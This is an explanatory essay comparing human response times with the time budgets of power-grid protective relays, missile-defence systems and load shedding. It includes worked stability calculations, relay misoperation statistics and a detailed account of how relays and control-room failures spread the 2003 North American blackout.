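# Control loops too fast for human approval: power-grid relays, missile defence and market circuit breakers

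## When does waiting for a human become a hazard?

Many automatic systems run a control loop, a repeated cycle of measuring a situation, deciding what to do and acting. The relays that protect power lines, the batteries that shoot down missiles and rockets, and the rules that halt trading on stock exchanges run much faster loops than a thermostat does, and a person who had to approve every action could answer too late for the action to do any good. People still write the conditions under which the machine acts, choose when to switch it on, and take over after the first moments. Engineers, armies and market regulators have decades of experience in dividing decisions between people and machines, some of it gained from blackouts and the deaths of friendly aircrew.

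Generators lose step with the rest of the grid if a short circuit on a high-voltage line beside a power station outlasts a limit called the critical clearing time. *Protection System Reliability* (2009), a technical paper from NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, gives the example of a line whose protection must isolate a fault within 9 cycles of the alternating current, or 0.15 seconds at 60 cycles a second. *Modelling of human alarm handling response times* (Stanton and Baber, 2008) pools 13 studies of people responding to alarms. The shortest time it gives for noticing an alarm, before reading it, is about a second, which is more than six times the limit for that line.

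Whether a system can wait for human approval depends on its time budget and approval latency. The time budget is the time between the first detectable sign of danger and the last moment when action still helps. Approval latency is the time from the system's request for a decision to a person's answer taking effect. Approval is possible only if the latency plus the time the machine needs to sense and act is less than the budget. By NERC's figures, a fast relay needs about 2 cycles to detect a fault and the breaker needs another 2 to open, which leaves 5 cycles of the 9-cycle budget, or 0.083 seconds, for human approval.

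### What goes into a person's answer

Approval latency has four parts: noticing the request, understanding the situation, deciding, and carrying out the decision. Stanton and Baber divide the process slightly differently, but their figures fit these parts fairly well. For noticing, people took 1 to 2 seconds to detect the alarm and another 1 to 7 to acknowledge it. For understanding, they took 2 to 6 seconds to make a first assessment and 6 to 30 to search for the cause. The last stage, correction, took 7 to 45 seconds and seems to include both choosing a remedy and applying it. The stages total 17 to 90 seconds. Stanton and Baber also list 1.76 seconds for just choosing between alternative responses, a figure from research on people using computers; pressing a button takes 0.2 seconds.

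The 17-second figure is only a rough guide. The studies took place in laboratories and simulators for aviation, nuclear power and process control, and only six of the 13 tracked people until they took corrective action. The totals also add together extreme values from different experiments, though they match one real case fairly well.

On 5 October 1999 a commuter train ran through a red signal outside Paddington station in London and hit an oncoming high-speed train, killing 31 people. The signaller's workstation logged the first alarm 21 seconds before the collision, and he responded 18 seconds after the alarm. Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry, criticised the delay but conceded that a quicker response could not have prevented the crash. Stanton and Baber later modelled the signaller's task step by step, using the shortest published time for each step, and estimated that turning a signal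 to red took about 19 seconds. Of the 30 activities in their model, 24 were visual or mental and only four were manual, so a better button would have saved almost no time.

Experience probably caused part of the delay. In every earlier incident this signaller had dealt with, the train had stopped within the safety margin beyond the signal, and he watched the screen expecting this one to do the same. Typically only 1% of such alarms call for any action. Stanton and Baber cite experiments in which people were considerably slower to react to unreliable alarms, particularly when fewer than a quarter were genuine. So the system that sends the requests partly determines how long approval takes, because operators who receive many needless requests will be slower to answer the one that matters.

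The volume of alarms also affects how quickly operators respond. *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, in Chemical Processing, describes a test in which professional operators averaged 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest alarm rate and almost 26 at the highest. A backlog began to form at 30 alarms in ten minutes, as expected when alarms arrive every 20 seconds and each takes almost 26 to handle. Buddaraju (2011), in *Performance of control room operators in alarm management*, tested 25 pipeline and refinery operators and also found a significant difference in response time between alarm rates of 25 and 30.

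### How much time there is

ENTSO-E's *Determining generator fault clearing time for the synchronous zone of Continental Europe* (2017), from the association of European grid operators, uses 150 milliseconds as its example of a standard limit, which is close to the American figure. Some lines allow more time. NERC also works through cases with limits of 20 cycles (a third of a second) and 50 cycles (just over 0.8 seconds). Even the longest of these limits is shorter than the second or so a person takes to notice a fault.

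Public figures for rocket and missile warning times come from civil defence. The Embassy of Israel's *You Have 15 Seconds to Take Cover, Run!* puts the time to reach shelter at about 15 seconds for communities next to the Gaza Strip, and instructions reprinted by Israel National News allow 30 seconds at a distance of 10 to 20 kilometres. For ballistic missiles from Iran, civilians have about ten minutes after the launch alert, and sirens sound 90 seconds before impact, according to The Times of Israel's *IDF Home Front Command set to alter warning times for Iranian attacks*.

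| Danger | Time available | What the figure measures | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grid fault near a power station | 0.15 seconds | Longest the fault may last | NERC; ENTSO-E |
| Short-range rocket | about 15 seconds | Civilians' time to reach shelter | Embassy of Israel |
| Ballistic missile from Iran | about 10 minutes | Civilians' time after the launch alert | The Times of Israel |

The two military rows show only roughly how much time a defending crew has. Its radar detects the rocket before the siren sounds, but the interceptor needs time to fly, so the crew's last chance to act comes well before impact. A market crash has no comparable row because nothing physical sets the deadline. The deadline depends on how fast prices fall and how many traders sell as they do, so exchanges have had to set a limit by rule.

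A person needs 17 to 90 seconds to respond, which is too slow for a grid fault. A short-range rocket leaves too little time for someone who starts unprepared and has to investigate. The ten minutes a ballistic missile allows are enough for a considered decision about one missile, but might not be enough for a salvo. One person judging thirty missiles in turn would use all ten minutes at about 20 seconds each, the time control-room operators need for an alarm.

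### Three ways to attach a person to a fast loop

Designers have three basic arrangements to choose from, and they differ most in what happens when nobody answers.

- **Prior consent:** the machine does nothing until a person approves the particular action. If no answer comes in time, nothing happens and the danger runs its course.
- **Veto window:** the machine will act unless a person stops it within a set time. If no answer comes, it acts, rightly or wrongly.
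- **Preset authority:** people fix the conditions for action beforehand and the machine applies them alone. It sends no request, so an absent or overloaded operator makes no difference to the action.

All three appear on the engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-step scale of automation, which Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) adapted for a US Army audience in *The Human Side of Automation*. At step five the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves, and at step six it gives the operator a limited time to veto it. From step seven upwards it acts first and informs the operator afterwards, or only on request, or not at all. One weapon can move between steps. In Hawley and colleagues' example, an operator of the Patriot air-defence system switches from semi-automatic to automatic mode when the target is a ballistic missile.

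Whether the veto window is a real compromise depends largely on its length. If it closes before a person can understand the situation, their silence is not evidence of approval, and the system is in effect acting on preset authority. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, a proposal from an advocacy group, would set a default minimum of five seconds for lethal decisions about people or platforms. On Stanton and Baber's fastest figures, five seconds is enough to notice an alarm, acknowledge it and make a first assessment, with one second left to find the cause. A crew already watching for one kind of threat should do better than a control-room operator interrupted by an alarm, but five seconds is still a weak check.

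The same proposal exempts weapons that intercept munitions in flight, on the ground that physics determines how long they have to act. Vehicle-mounted systems such as Trophy defeat incoming anti-tank rockets within milliseconds. The exemption also covers the gun that the US Army uses against rockets and mortar rounds. Kenney (2012), in *C-RAM transforms defense tactics*, reports that a human operator certifies the gun's target, even though soldiers under fire have just seconds to take cover. Kenney doesn't say how long certification takes, so it is hard to know how much checking it involves. Still, the example suggests that a person can give approval before a very fast system acts if they are already on watch and have one narrow question to answer.

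Preset authority moves the human decision earlier. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, gives the example of the US Navy's Phalanx, the gun from which the Army's version derives. An operator normally controls it directly, but when more threats come in than a person can track, the operator switches on an automatic mode and the gun engages them by itself. Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the US directive on autonomous weapons in 2023, points out that the directive requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force but not a "human in the loop". He would drop that phrase because it falsely implies continuous supervision.

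Switching on the automatic mode is a human decision, but the operator makes it for a kind of situation, before seeing every target the gun will engage. The result depends on how well the preset conditions distinguish threats from harmless objects. Hawley and colleagues attribute the 2003 friendly-fire shootings by Patriot batteries to misclassified radar tracks, which is a failure to make that distinction.

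### Missed actions, false actions and safe states

A fast system can fail to act against a real danger, which is a missed action, or act when there is no real danger, which is a false action. Relay engineers call avoiding missed actions dependability and avoiding false ones security. The industry's definition of a relay misoperation, which ReliabilityFirst's *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025) repeats, covers delay in operating as well as failure to operate and operating when not required.

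Reducing one type of error tends to increase the other. NERC gives the example of duplicate relays, where a second relay lowers the chance that a fault goes uncleared but raises the chance of a needless disconnection. Suppose each relay independently misses a real fault with probability *p* and trips without cause with probability *q*. If either relay can open the breaker, a fault is missed only when both fail, which has probability *p*². A false trip requires only one mistake, so its probability rises to 1 − (1 − *q*)², or nearly 2*q*. With *p* and *q* both at 1%, misses fall to 0.01% and false trips rise to about 2%. If both relays must trip to open the breaker, misses rise to about 2% and false trips fall to 0.01%.

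A human approver works like that last arrangement. Nothing happens unless the machine and the person agree, so false actions become rarer and missed ones more common, especially if the person is slow. The reduction in false actions also depends on the person and the machine making errors independently. If the person sees only what the machine displays and has no time to look elsewhere, the two will tend to make the same mistakes, and the extra check will prevent fewer false actions than the formula predicts.

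Practitioners often move back and forth along this trade-off without settling. *Dependability Versus Security* (Pond, Lu and Mack, 2009) describes the usual pattern at electric utilities. After a relay fails to trip, engineers make it more sensitive. Some years later it trips needlessly, and they are tempted to undo the change. One compromise is to delay the most sensitive detectors by 5 to 7 cycles, roughly a tenth of a second, which adds considerable security against needless trips but means the faintest faults are cleared more slowly.

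Pond and colleagues also argue that the trade-off is less strict than it looks, because modern relays can combine more measurements and reduce both errors, though utilities often copy the old settings into the new equipment. One of the three worked for a relay manufacturer, but their reasoning holds up. Reducing one error increases the other only when the amount of information is fixed. Better information reduces both, and waiting is one way to get it if there is time.

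How much harm a false action does depends a good deal on whether the system has a safe state, meaning a condition in which it can wait without intolerable harm. Disconnected power lines and halted markets are both in safe states. Where a safe state exists, the machine can enter it at once, and people can then decide whether and how to resume. Pond and colleagues note, however, that needless trips cause outages and can threaten the stability of the wider system, so a state that is safe for one line may not be safe for the grid around it. A crew facing an incoming rocket has no safe state to wait in, because the rocket keeps flying while they decide, and if they destroy a friendly aircraft by mistake, they can't undo it.

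A short time budget therefore shows that approval would come late, not that the machine should act alone. Waiting is a hazard only when the likely harm from delay is greater than the likely harm from a wrong action, taking into account both the probability and the severity of each. A relay that trips unnecessarily usually cuts off some customers for a while, whereas a missed fault beside a power station can do far more damage. For a missile battery, the comparison could go either way, depending on whether the object on the radar is more likely to be a warhead or a returning friendly aircraft.

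## Why do power-grid relays trip without asking an operator?

A protective relay is a device that detects an electrical fault and signals a breaker to disconnect the faulty equipment. Engineers let it act without an operator's approval, on settings sometimes fixed years in advance, because a bad fault can throw a generator out of step with the grid in a quarter of a second or less, and a needless trip usually does little harm.

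### What a fault does to a generator

In a power station, a turbine turns a heavy rotor, and the electrical load on the generator holds it back. At a steady speed the two forces balance. A short circuit close to the station cuts the voltage almost to zero, so the generator can send hardly any power to the grid. The turbine's valves can't shut off the steam or water in a tenth of a second, so it keeps pushing as hard as before and the rotor speeds up.

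The swing equation relates this imbalance to the movement of the rotor:

(2H / ωₛ) × d²δ/dt² = Pₘ − Pₑ

The angle δ is how far the rotor has moved ahead of the rest of the grid. Pₘ is the mechanical power coming in from the turbine and Pₑ is the electrical power going out, both as fractions of the generator's rating. The normal speed, ωₛ, is 2π times the grid frequency. The inertia constant, H, is the rotor's kinetic energy at normal speed divided by the generator's rating. A machine with an H of 4 seconds stores enough energy to supply its full rated output for 4 seconds. The larger H is, the more slowly the rotor speeds up.

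In normal running, a generator's electrical output is Pₑ = Pₘₐₓ sin δ, where Pₘₐₓ is the most power the connection can carry and δ is the rotor angle. Output rises with the angle up to 90 degrees and falls beyond it. If a fault blocks all power transfer while the rotor moves from its starting angle δ₀ to δ₁, the angle at which the breaker clears the fault, Pₑ is zero and the rotor gains energy proportional to the area Pₘ(δ₁ − δ₀) on a graph of power against angle, where Pₘ is the turbine's power. After the fault, output exceeds Pₘ, which slows the rotor. It can keep slowing only until it reaches δ₂ = π − δ₀, where output has fallen back to Pₘ. If the rotor passes δ₂, it speeds up again and falls out of step with the grid.

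The braking available is the area between the two power curves, ∫(Pₘₐₓ sin δ − Pₘ)dδ, taken from δ₁ to δ₂. By the equal-area criterion, the generator stays in step if this area is at least as large as the area it gained during the fault. Setting the two equal gives the largest safe value of δ₁:

cos δ₁ = (Pₘ / Pₘₐₓ)(π − 2δ₀) − cos δ₀

The last step turns the angle into a time. With Pₑ at zero the acceleration is constant, so the swing equation integrates to δ = δ₀ + ωₛPₘt² / 4H. Solving for t at the largest safe angle gives the critical clearing time:

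t = √[4H(δ₁ − δ₀) / (ωₛPₘ)]

NPTEL's *Transient Stability*, a chapter from an Indian engineering course, works through a 50 Hz generator with H = 4 seconds, Pₘ = 0.9 and Pₘₐₓ = 2.2164. A breaker opens by mistake and then closes again, but the arithmetic is the same for a short circuit that blocks all power. The starting angle is 0.4182 radians (24 degrees) and the largest safe angle is 1.5486 radians (89 degrees). The formula gives the longest safe interruption as √[16 × 1.1304 / (314.16 × 0.9)], or about 0.253 seconds. In a computer simulation of the same generator, the rotor settled into a stable swing after an interruption of 0.253 seconds but lost step after one of 0.2531 seconds. At the critical moment the rotor is turning less than 3% too fast, so an operator watching a speed dial would see very little change.

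The limit depends on the generator's load and inertia. Halving the load with the same Pₘₐₓ gives a limit of 0.45 seconds, while halving the inertia at the original load gives 0.18 seconds. The example slightly overstates the limit because it assumes that the connection returns to full strength. Clearing a real fault usually means disconnecting a line, which lowers Pₘₐₓ and shortens the time.

Waiting for human approval would limit how much power this generator could safely produce. By the same formulas, if clearing the fault took one second, about as long as a person takes just to notice an alarm, the generator would have to run at about 0.13 of its rating to survive. That is a seventh of its output in the example. GE Vernova's *The Philosophy of Protective Relaying*, a textbook chapter from the 1950s, says that faster relays let existing lines carry more power and are a relatively cheap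 alternative to building new ones.

European law requires each transmission operator to keep its clearing times shorter than the critical time it has calculated, for any fault that could destabilise the system over a wide area. ENTSO-E quotes this rule from Article 39 of the EU's guideline on system operation. The rule doesn't set a safety margin. Operators who answered an ENTSO-E survey put the accuracy of their calculations at 5 to 10 milliseconds, and their margins ranged from nothing to a fixed 50 milliseconds. Most of them add some caution by assuming bad starting conditions, with the generator at full rated power and a short circuit across all three phases. The critical time for a single-phase fault is roughly twice as long.

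### One fault from start to finish

When lightning strikes a high-voltage line, current can arc across an insulator. Instrument transformers at each end of the line scale the voltage and current down to levels the relay can measure. A common type, the distance relay, divides voltage by current to calculate the circuit's impedance, which drops sharply in a short circuit and is lower the closer the fault is. If the impedance falls inside the preset range, the relay closes a contact that sends current to the breaker's trip coil.

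Kasztenny and Rostron (2018) explain in *Circuit Breaker Ratings* that the breaker's mechanism then pulls its contacts apart, but the current continues to flow between them as an arc. The breaker can normally put the arc out only when the alternating current next passes through zero, which adds half to three-quarters of a cycle that no improvement in the relay can remove.

*Improving Breaker Failure Clearing Times* (Atienza and Moxley, 2009) gives maximum times for each step at 60 Hz. Atienza and Moxley both worked for a relay manufacturer, and their "faster" column relies on the equipment that company was selling at the time.

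| Step | Traditional equipment | Faster equipment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relay detects the fault | 25 ms | 13 ms |
| Trip contact closes | 6 ms | 1 ms |
| Breaker interrupts the current | 50 ms | 33 ms |
| Normal clearing, total | 81 ms | 48 ms |
| Clearing when the first breaker fails, total | 225 ms | 144 ms |

Relays have become faster since then. Kasztenny and Rostron report that relays once typically took one cycle, about 17 milliseconds, to operate and that newer designs need only a few milliseconds. A 4-millisecond relay would cut the 48 milliseconds in the table to about 38, nearly all of it taken up by the breaker. However, a fault current often starts with a lopsided component that fades over several cycles, and a breaker that opens sooner has to interrupt more of it. Kasztenny and Rostron calculate that the margins utilities normally allow when they buy breakers should cover this.

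When a relay signals a breaker to trip, it also starts a timer in a breaker-failure relay in case the breaker sticks. If current is still flowing when the timer runs out, the second relay trips all the neighbouring breakers that could be feeding the fault. With traditional equipment the timer runs for 6.5 cycles, or 108 milliseconds. This includes 3 cycles for the breaker to work, 1.5 to confirm that the current has stopped and a safety margin of 2.

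This backup must be fast because the time limit is the same whichever breaker clears the fault. On the American line with a 9-cycle limit, a traditional breaker-failure scheme would finish about 75 milliseconds too late, while the fastest combination in the table would finish about 6 milliseconds before the limit. ENTSO-E warns that typical breaker-failure schemes may be too slow for very large generating units, of about a gigawatt, and not every European operator it surveyed includes this case in its stability studies.

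Atienza and Moxley found time to save in almost every part of the process, but they kept the 2-cycle safety margin. Without it, a breaker that is merely slow would set off the backup, and disconnecting everything around the fault "will almost certainly cause severe system stress". They would even lengthen the wait under light load, when the critical time is longer. Relays could measure the angle between the two ends of a line and switch to a slower timer. They recommend switching only between settings that engineers have worked out, tested and approved beforehand, because continuously changing settings would be hard to test or model.

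### Which relay acts, and which one waits

A trip should remove the faulty equipment and as little else as possible, so engineers divide the grid into protection zones, one for each generator, transformer, line and busbar (the heavy conductor that joins several circuits in a substation). A fault in a zone trips all of that zone's breakers and no others. Neighbouring zones overlap slightly, usually around a breaker. A fault in the overlap trips more breakers than necessary, but GE Vernova calls this the lesser evil because a fault in a gap between zones would trip none.

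Backup relays cover the same equipment from further away, preferably from another substation, so that a dead battery or a broken instrument transformer doesn't disable both the primary and backup relays. They start timing as soon as they detect the fault and reset if the primary relay clears it, so the delay gives another relay, rather than an operator, the chance to prevent the backup trip. GE Vernova says the delay must be long enough for the slowest primary relay on any of the neighbouring equipment to operate. On transmission lines this typically comes to a few tenths of a second. Engineers also make backup relays wait because they disconnect a larger area when they trip.

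GE Vernova's chapter leaves some work to operators. Where trouble develops slowly, a relay may only sound an alarm, and a skilled operator can sometimes correct the problem without taking an important machine out of service. But where equipment needs quick and accurate action, it is "unwise to rely on an operator", who will have other things to do in an emergency. The chapter attributes some of the preference for operators to bad experiences with relays that tripped wrongly. It calls the attitude understandable but says it "cannot be supported logically". That seems too harsh as a general verdict, since a record of false trips is a good reason not to leave a slow problem to a relay. The verdict is correct for short circuits, because an operator can't act in time.

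### When the whole grid runs short of power

Relays also act when there is no short circuit but generation falls short of demand. If a large power station disconnects, the remaining generators have to supply more power than their turbines provide. The difference comes from the kinetic energy of their rotors, so every rotor on the grid slows down and the frequency falls. The swing equation, applied to all the generators together, gives the initial rate of fall as f × ΔP / (2H), where f is the normal frequency, ΔP is the missing share of power and H is the generators' combined inertia constant.

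On a 50 Hz grid with an average H of 4 seconds, losing a tenth of the power makes the frequency fall at 0.625 Hz per second. It would reach 49 Hz, where automatic load shedding begins in continental Europe, in 1.6 seconds. Losing a hundredth of the power would stretch this to 16 seconds, which gives other controls time to stop the fall. (Both figures leave those controls out of the calculation.)

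Automatic load shedding disconnects customers to bring demand down to supply. Relays in substations measure the frequency and cut off a block of customers when it drops below a preset level. If the frequency keeps falling, relays with lower thresholds cut off more blocks. This is a harsher use of preset authority than clearing a fault, because the customers who lose power have done nothing wrong and their equipment is sound. Engineers and regulators decide beforehand how much to cut at each step and which circuits to spare. Without load shedding, generators would start to disconnect to avoid damage from the low frequency, worsening the shortage.

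Ordinary disturbances seldom get that far, because several slower control loops act first:

- **Within seconds:** governors on the turbines respond to the falling frequency by admitting more steam or water. Batteries can respond faster still, and the American Public Power Association (2026), summarising NERC's latest annual review, lists rapid frequency response among the services they now provide.
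- **Over the following minutes:** a computer in the control centre adjusts the output of selected power stations to return the frequency to normal.
- **Over longer periods:** operators start reserve plants, buy power from neighbours and rearrange the schedule, so that the fast reserves are free for the next disturbance.

Operators can order load shedding, or cutting off customers, if a shortage builds slowly enough, as when demand gradually exceeds supply on a cold evening. NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) counts 71 hours of operator-initiated load shedding during the most serious category of energy emergency in 2021, none in 2023 and 0.4 in 2024. Load shedding is automatic when the grid suddenly loses a power station.

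The fast layers do not depend on the control room. In 2024, NERC recorded 42 events in which operators lost some function of the computer systems they use to monitor and control the grid, and none led to the loss of a generator, a transmission line or any customers. If every relay had needed an operator's consent, these failures could have caused such losses.

### What people decide, and when

People exercise most of their judgement in advance, when they choose the relay settings. Engineers model the grid, simulate faults at its critical points and calculate the critical time, which is the longest each fault may last. They then set each relay's thresholds and delays so that it trips before the critical time but after any relay that should trip first. ENTSO-E describes studies for the connection of new plants, for each season, for the month ahead when maintenance will take lines out of service,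 and for two to ten years ahead. A department outside the control room usually does this work. Conditions on the day may differ from anything it studied, so it relies mainly on pessimistic assumptions to allow for the difference.

Mandatory standards limit what engineers may choose. *NERC SPCWG Activities Report to ERCOT SPWG* (Ndusorouwa, 2026), which covers the work of NERC's protection working group, lists three. One covers maintenance, another requires power-station owners to coordinate their relays with the generator's limits and controls, and the third covers loadability, the amount of power a line can carry before its relays trip. The third is necessary because heavy load lowers the impedance that a distance relay measures, so a badly chosen setting can make the relay treat a busy line as faulty.

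Correcting the rules behind a relay's settings can take years, even though the relay can clear a fault in three cycles. The coordination standard was drafted with conventional generators in mind and doesn't adequately cover other kinds of plant, such as solar. Two revised drafts failed industry votes, with 39% approval in 2022 and 44% in 2023, and by July 2026 Ndusorouwa had no progress to report.

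According to a GE Vernova chapter, relays are idle nearly all the time. Those on transmission lines may operate several times a year, and some others only once in several years, so a defect can stay hidden until the relay has to work. Utilities periodically test installed relays using a written procedure, and some also run field tests of the whole chain from instrument transformer to breaker. A tester who doesn't know the equipment thoroughly can do more harm than good, according to the chapter.

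Every real trip serves as another test. Relays and fault recorders store the voltages and currents, and engineers use these records to check whether the right breakers opened in the right order. They also check the relays that did not trip. GE Vernova considers a long record of correct operation, including not tripping when a relay shouldn't, the best evidence that settings are right.

People have most control over reconnection. Many faults on overhead lines, such as those caused by lightning, clear once the current stops, so automatic equipment often closes the breaker again after a short pause. If the fault is still there, the relay trips again and the line stays out until operators decide what to do. A breaker-failure trip normally works through a lockout relay, which holds the breakers open until somebody resets it. Operators then inspect or isolate the damaged equipment and restore the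 rest in stages, matching generation to load. They gain little by hurrying once the line is disconnected, and closing a breaker while the fault remains would cause another trip.

The working group has also begun to discuss how AI could be used in protection, holding a brainstorming session in June 2026. Ndusorouwa mentions research by the Electric Power Research Institute on a tool that reads substation diagrams and develops relay settings. An engineer has time to check the results of both tasks before any relay acts on them.

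### How often relays get it wrong

A false trip is usually tolerable because planners design the grid to keep running after the loss of any single line, transformer or generator, whatever the cause. Power then flows by another route. If a relay fails to trip, the fault continues until a slower backup relay disconnects a larger area, and by then a generator may have fallen out of step with the grid. GE Vernova therefore advises engineers who must choose between the two risks to accept the false trip. In its experience, failures to trip and late trips had caused far more major shutdowns than false trips had.

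That experience is about seventy years old, and the balance has probably shifted since. In 2018, Kasztenny and Rostron called security, meaning the avoidance of needless trips, "the paramount performance factor". Important lines now have duplicate relays and breaker-failure schemes, which make missed trips less likely but needless trips more likely. Needless trips are by far the largest category in NERC's misoperation data.

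In 2024 NERC counted 1,085 misoperations against 19,370 protection-system operations, a rate of 5.6%. The rate was 6.4% in 2020, and NERC found the fall in 2024 statistically significant. Its regional figures work out at 4.3% for Texas and 12.3% for the north-east. NERC attributes the recent rise in the north-east partly to flooding, repeated misoperations by equipment awaiting repair, and a change in what one company reported, so the gap between regions reflects more than how well the relays work.

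Relays misjudge situations less often than the rate of one wrong operation in 18 suggests, because the total leaves out correct decisions not to trip. Each fault disturbs the voltage and current at many nearby relays, and most of them rightly do nothing. However, the errors tend to occur at bad moments. Of the 60 transmission-related events in 2024 that were serious enough to enter NERC's event analysis, 34 involved a misoperation. That share shows that a false trip is more harmful when the grid is already in difficulty, although it doesn't show that relays caused 57% of the events, which are a selected group. Several false trips in succession can help to spread a blackout.

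The most common causes of relay misoperations across North America are incorrect settings and relay failures. WECC, the reliability body for the western grid, attributed 41% of misoperations in 2024 to incorrect settings and 14% to relay failures. Settings errors there rose by nearly 60% in a year, even though the overall misoperation rate fell to 4.55%, the lowest in five years. In the last quarter of 2025, WECC recorded 53 misoperations and 1,223 operations, a rate of 4.3%.

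An incorrect relay setting is a human mistake that may take effect years after it was made. Because relays act on preset instructions, people make these mistakes at the design stage rather than during an emergency. Engineers then have time to catch an error, but no alarm alerts them to it. NERC's working group plans to publish its first annual study of misoperations, covering incorrect settings and relay failures, by the end of 2026.

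## What do major blackouts show about fast relays and slow operators?

On 14 August 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario. Operators in Ohio had an hour between the loss of the first major line and the start of the collapse, but their alarm system had failed and they didn't know they needed to act. Relays then spread the outage across the north-east in about seven minutes, and many of them tripped lines that had no fault. On 28 April 2025 mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their power after a rise in voltage. Some of the equipment that could have lowered the voltage had to be switched by hand, but investigators also found several other causes.

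### An hour without alarms

The 2003 blackout began around Cleveland and Akron, in the territory of the utility FirstEnergy. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the utility's alarm software stalled shortly after 14:14 while processing a single event. The system had no alarm for its own failure. New data piled up behind the event until it overflowed the program's memory buffers. The main server failed at 14:41, and the program moved, still stalled, to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Support engineers received automatic pages about both failures. They restarted the main server at 15:08 and saw that every program was running, but the alarms still didn't work, and the engineers didn't ask the control room about them.

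FirstEnergy lost three of its 345-kilovolt lines over the next half-hour, all because it had let trees grow too close to them. The first tripped at 15:05 while carrying only 44% of its rated load, the second at 15:32 and the third at 15:41. Each time, the relays correctly disconnected a short circuit, and the power moved to the remaining lines. Under NERC's rules, FirstEnergy had 30 minutes from the first loss to reduce the load on its other lines so that the grid could survive losing one more, but its operators didn't know that the first line had tripped.

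People outside the control room phoned FirstEnergy's operators with warnings. At 14:32 American Electric Power (AEP), a neighbouring utility, reported that a line the two companies shared had tripped and closed again. FirstEnergy's operator had no matching alarm and took no action. AEP called again at 15:19 after its own relay confirmed the event, and got the same response. A minute later AEP's staff decided to treat the relay's record as a "fluke". An operator at a nuclear power station called FirstEnergy three times between 15:35 and 15:46, each time with worse news about the voltage. At about 15:45 FirstEnergy's shift supervisor told his manager that they seemed to be losing the system, but the company never declared an emergency.

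The operators could have found most of the missing information themselves. The alarms had failed, but the control system generally kept collecting valid measurements and sending them to neighbouring control rooms. However, someone had to suspect a problem before searching the many screens, and the room had no wall map to show at a glance which lines were out. The operator responsible for voltage sat across the hall from the others, each kept a separate handwritten log, and none had practised emergencies on a simulator. *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, another report on the event, therefore rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause. That seems right, since the calls alone gave FirstEnergy enough reason to check its lines an hour before the collapse.

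A second control room, at the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), should have caught the problem. MISO oversaw reliability across the region and normally ran a computer model every five minutes to test whether the grid could survive another loss. At midday an analyst switched off the automatic runs to correct some faulty data, forgot to switch them back on and went to lunch. Colleagues noticed at 14:40, but the model then failed again because it had the wrong status for a line in southern Ohio. MISO did not have it fully working until 16:04, two minutes before the cascade began.

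Even the people who saw an overload lost time to procedure. At 15:35 American Electric Power asked PJM, the reliability coordinator for its own area, to cut 350 megawatts (MW) of scheduled power transfers. Most such requests are for 25 to 50 MW, so the staff first checked why this one was so large. The line they wanted to protect tripped six minutes later. Transfer cuts usually take 30 to 60 minutes to take effect, and the task force calculated that this one would have barely reduced the overload. Only cutting off customers around Cleveland could have helped.

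### How much load, and by when

The task force concluded that shedding 1,500 MW of load around Cleveland and Akron before 16:05:57 would have averted the blackout. That was about 12% of FirstEnergy's load that afternoon and 2.4% of the 61,800 MW eventually lost. In the task force's model, the cut raised the voltage at a critical substation from 90.8% to 95.9% of normal and reduced the current on the last major line into the area from 120% to 101% of its rating.

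Elsewhere in the same report, the task force is more doubtful. It calls 1,500 MW the minimum and warns that by about 15:46, when the control rooms had begun to understand the danger, even a large cut may have come too late. It doesn't fully reconcile this with the later deadline, but it notes that the amount needed grew quickly as more lines failed. The safest reading is that load shedding by FirstEnergy would very probably have worked for about 40 minutes after the first line was lost, and might have worked for another 20.

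Knowing about the danger at 15:46 might not have been enough, because FirstEnergy could disconnect few of its customers by remote control. Its emergency plan was for generation shortages, when a utility cuts off districts in rotation, and it relied on sending staff out to operate the switches. Sending them out, which is part of the approval latency, could have taken most of the 20 minutes.

Relays in Cleveland automatically disconnected about 1,750 MW of load between 16:10:39 and 16:10:50. This was more than enough to have prevented the blackout, but it came nearly five minutes too late. The relays responded to low frequency, and the frequency stayed close to normal until the grid began to break apart. In *Power System Instability*, a tutorial for relay engineers, Mozina describes falling voltage as the earlier warning and cautions that waiting for the frequency to drop may mean shedding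 load too late. *Relay Performance During Major System Disturbances* (Tziouvaras, 2006) includes recordings of another collapse in which voltage fell to about 80% of normal while the frequency barely changed. In 2003, some utilities already had relays that shed load on low voltage, but FirstEnergy had none.

### When a busy line looks like a fault

The distance relays on a transmission line usually have three detectors, each covering a different length of line, called zones 1, 2 and 3. These are not the same as the protection zones around each piece of equipment. Zone 1 covers the nearest 80% of the line and trips at once. Zone 2 covers the whole line and a little beyond, and trips after a short delay. Zone 3 is a backup for faults well past the far end, and trips after one or two seconds.

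A zone 3 detector has to trip at a higher impedance than the others to detect distant faults, so its threshold is closer to the impedance of an ordinary heavy load. A rise in current or a sag in voltage can then lower the measured impedance to that threshold.

Voltage was low and current was high on the line from Sammis to Star, FirstEnergy's last 345-kilovolt route into the Cleveland area from the south-east. By the task force's figures, the voltage at Star was 0.908 of normal and the current was 1.2 times the line's rating, so the impedance had dropped to 0.908 / 1.2, or 76% of its value at full rating and normal voltage. The flow of reactive power, which sustains voltage but does no useful work, was also nearly ten times as high as earlier in the day. This shifted the timing of the current relative to the voltage, as a short circuit does. At 16:05:57 a zone 3 relay, working as designed,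 tripped the line even though there was no fault.

Over the next five minutes, 13 more important lines tripped in the same way. On several of these, in Michigan, engineers had set zone 2 detectors to reach far past the end of the line, as zone 3 detectors do, but without zone 3's delay. At 16:10:38 the last major line connecting northern Ohio to Pennsylvania tripped, and the power that Cleveland and Detroit were drawing from the east had to go the other way round Lake Erie. The flow from Ontario into Michigan jumped from around 300 MW to 3,700 MW within about a second. Relays on the lines between Pennsylvania and New York registered the surge as a fault and tripped. By 16:13 more than 500 generating units had shut down.

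The task force judged that these relays "greatly expanded and accelerated" the blackout but didn't cause it. If the relays had not tripped on load, the lines might have carried the extra current for 20 or 30 minutes before sagging into something and causing a real short circuit. One smaller line in the area lasted about 20 minutes at 160 to 180% of its normal rating. The task force thought that a delay of 15 minutes to an hour might have let people recognise the problem and shed load.

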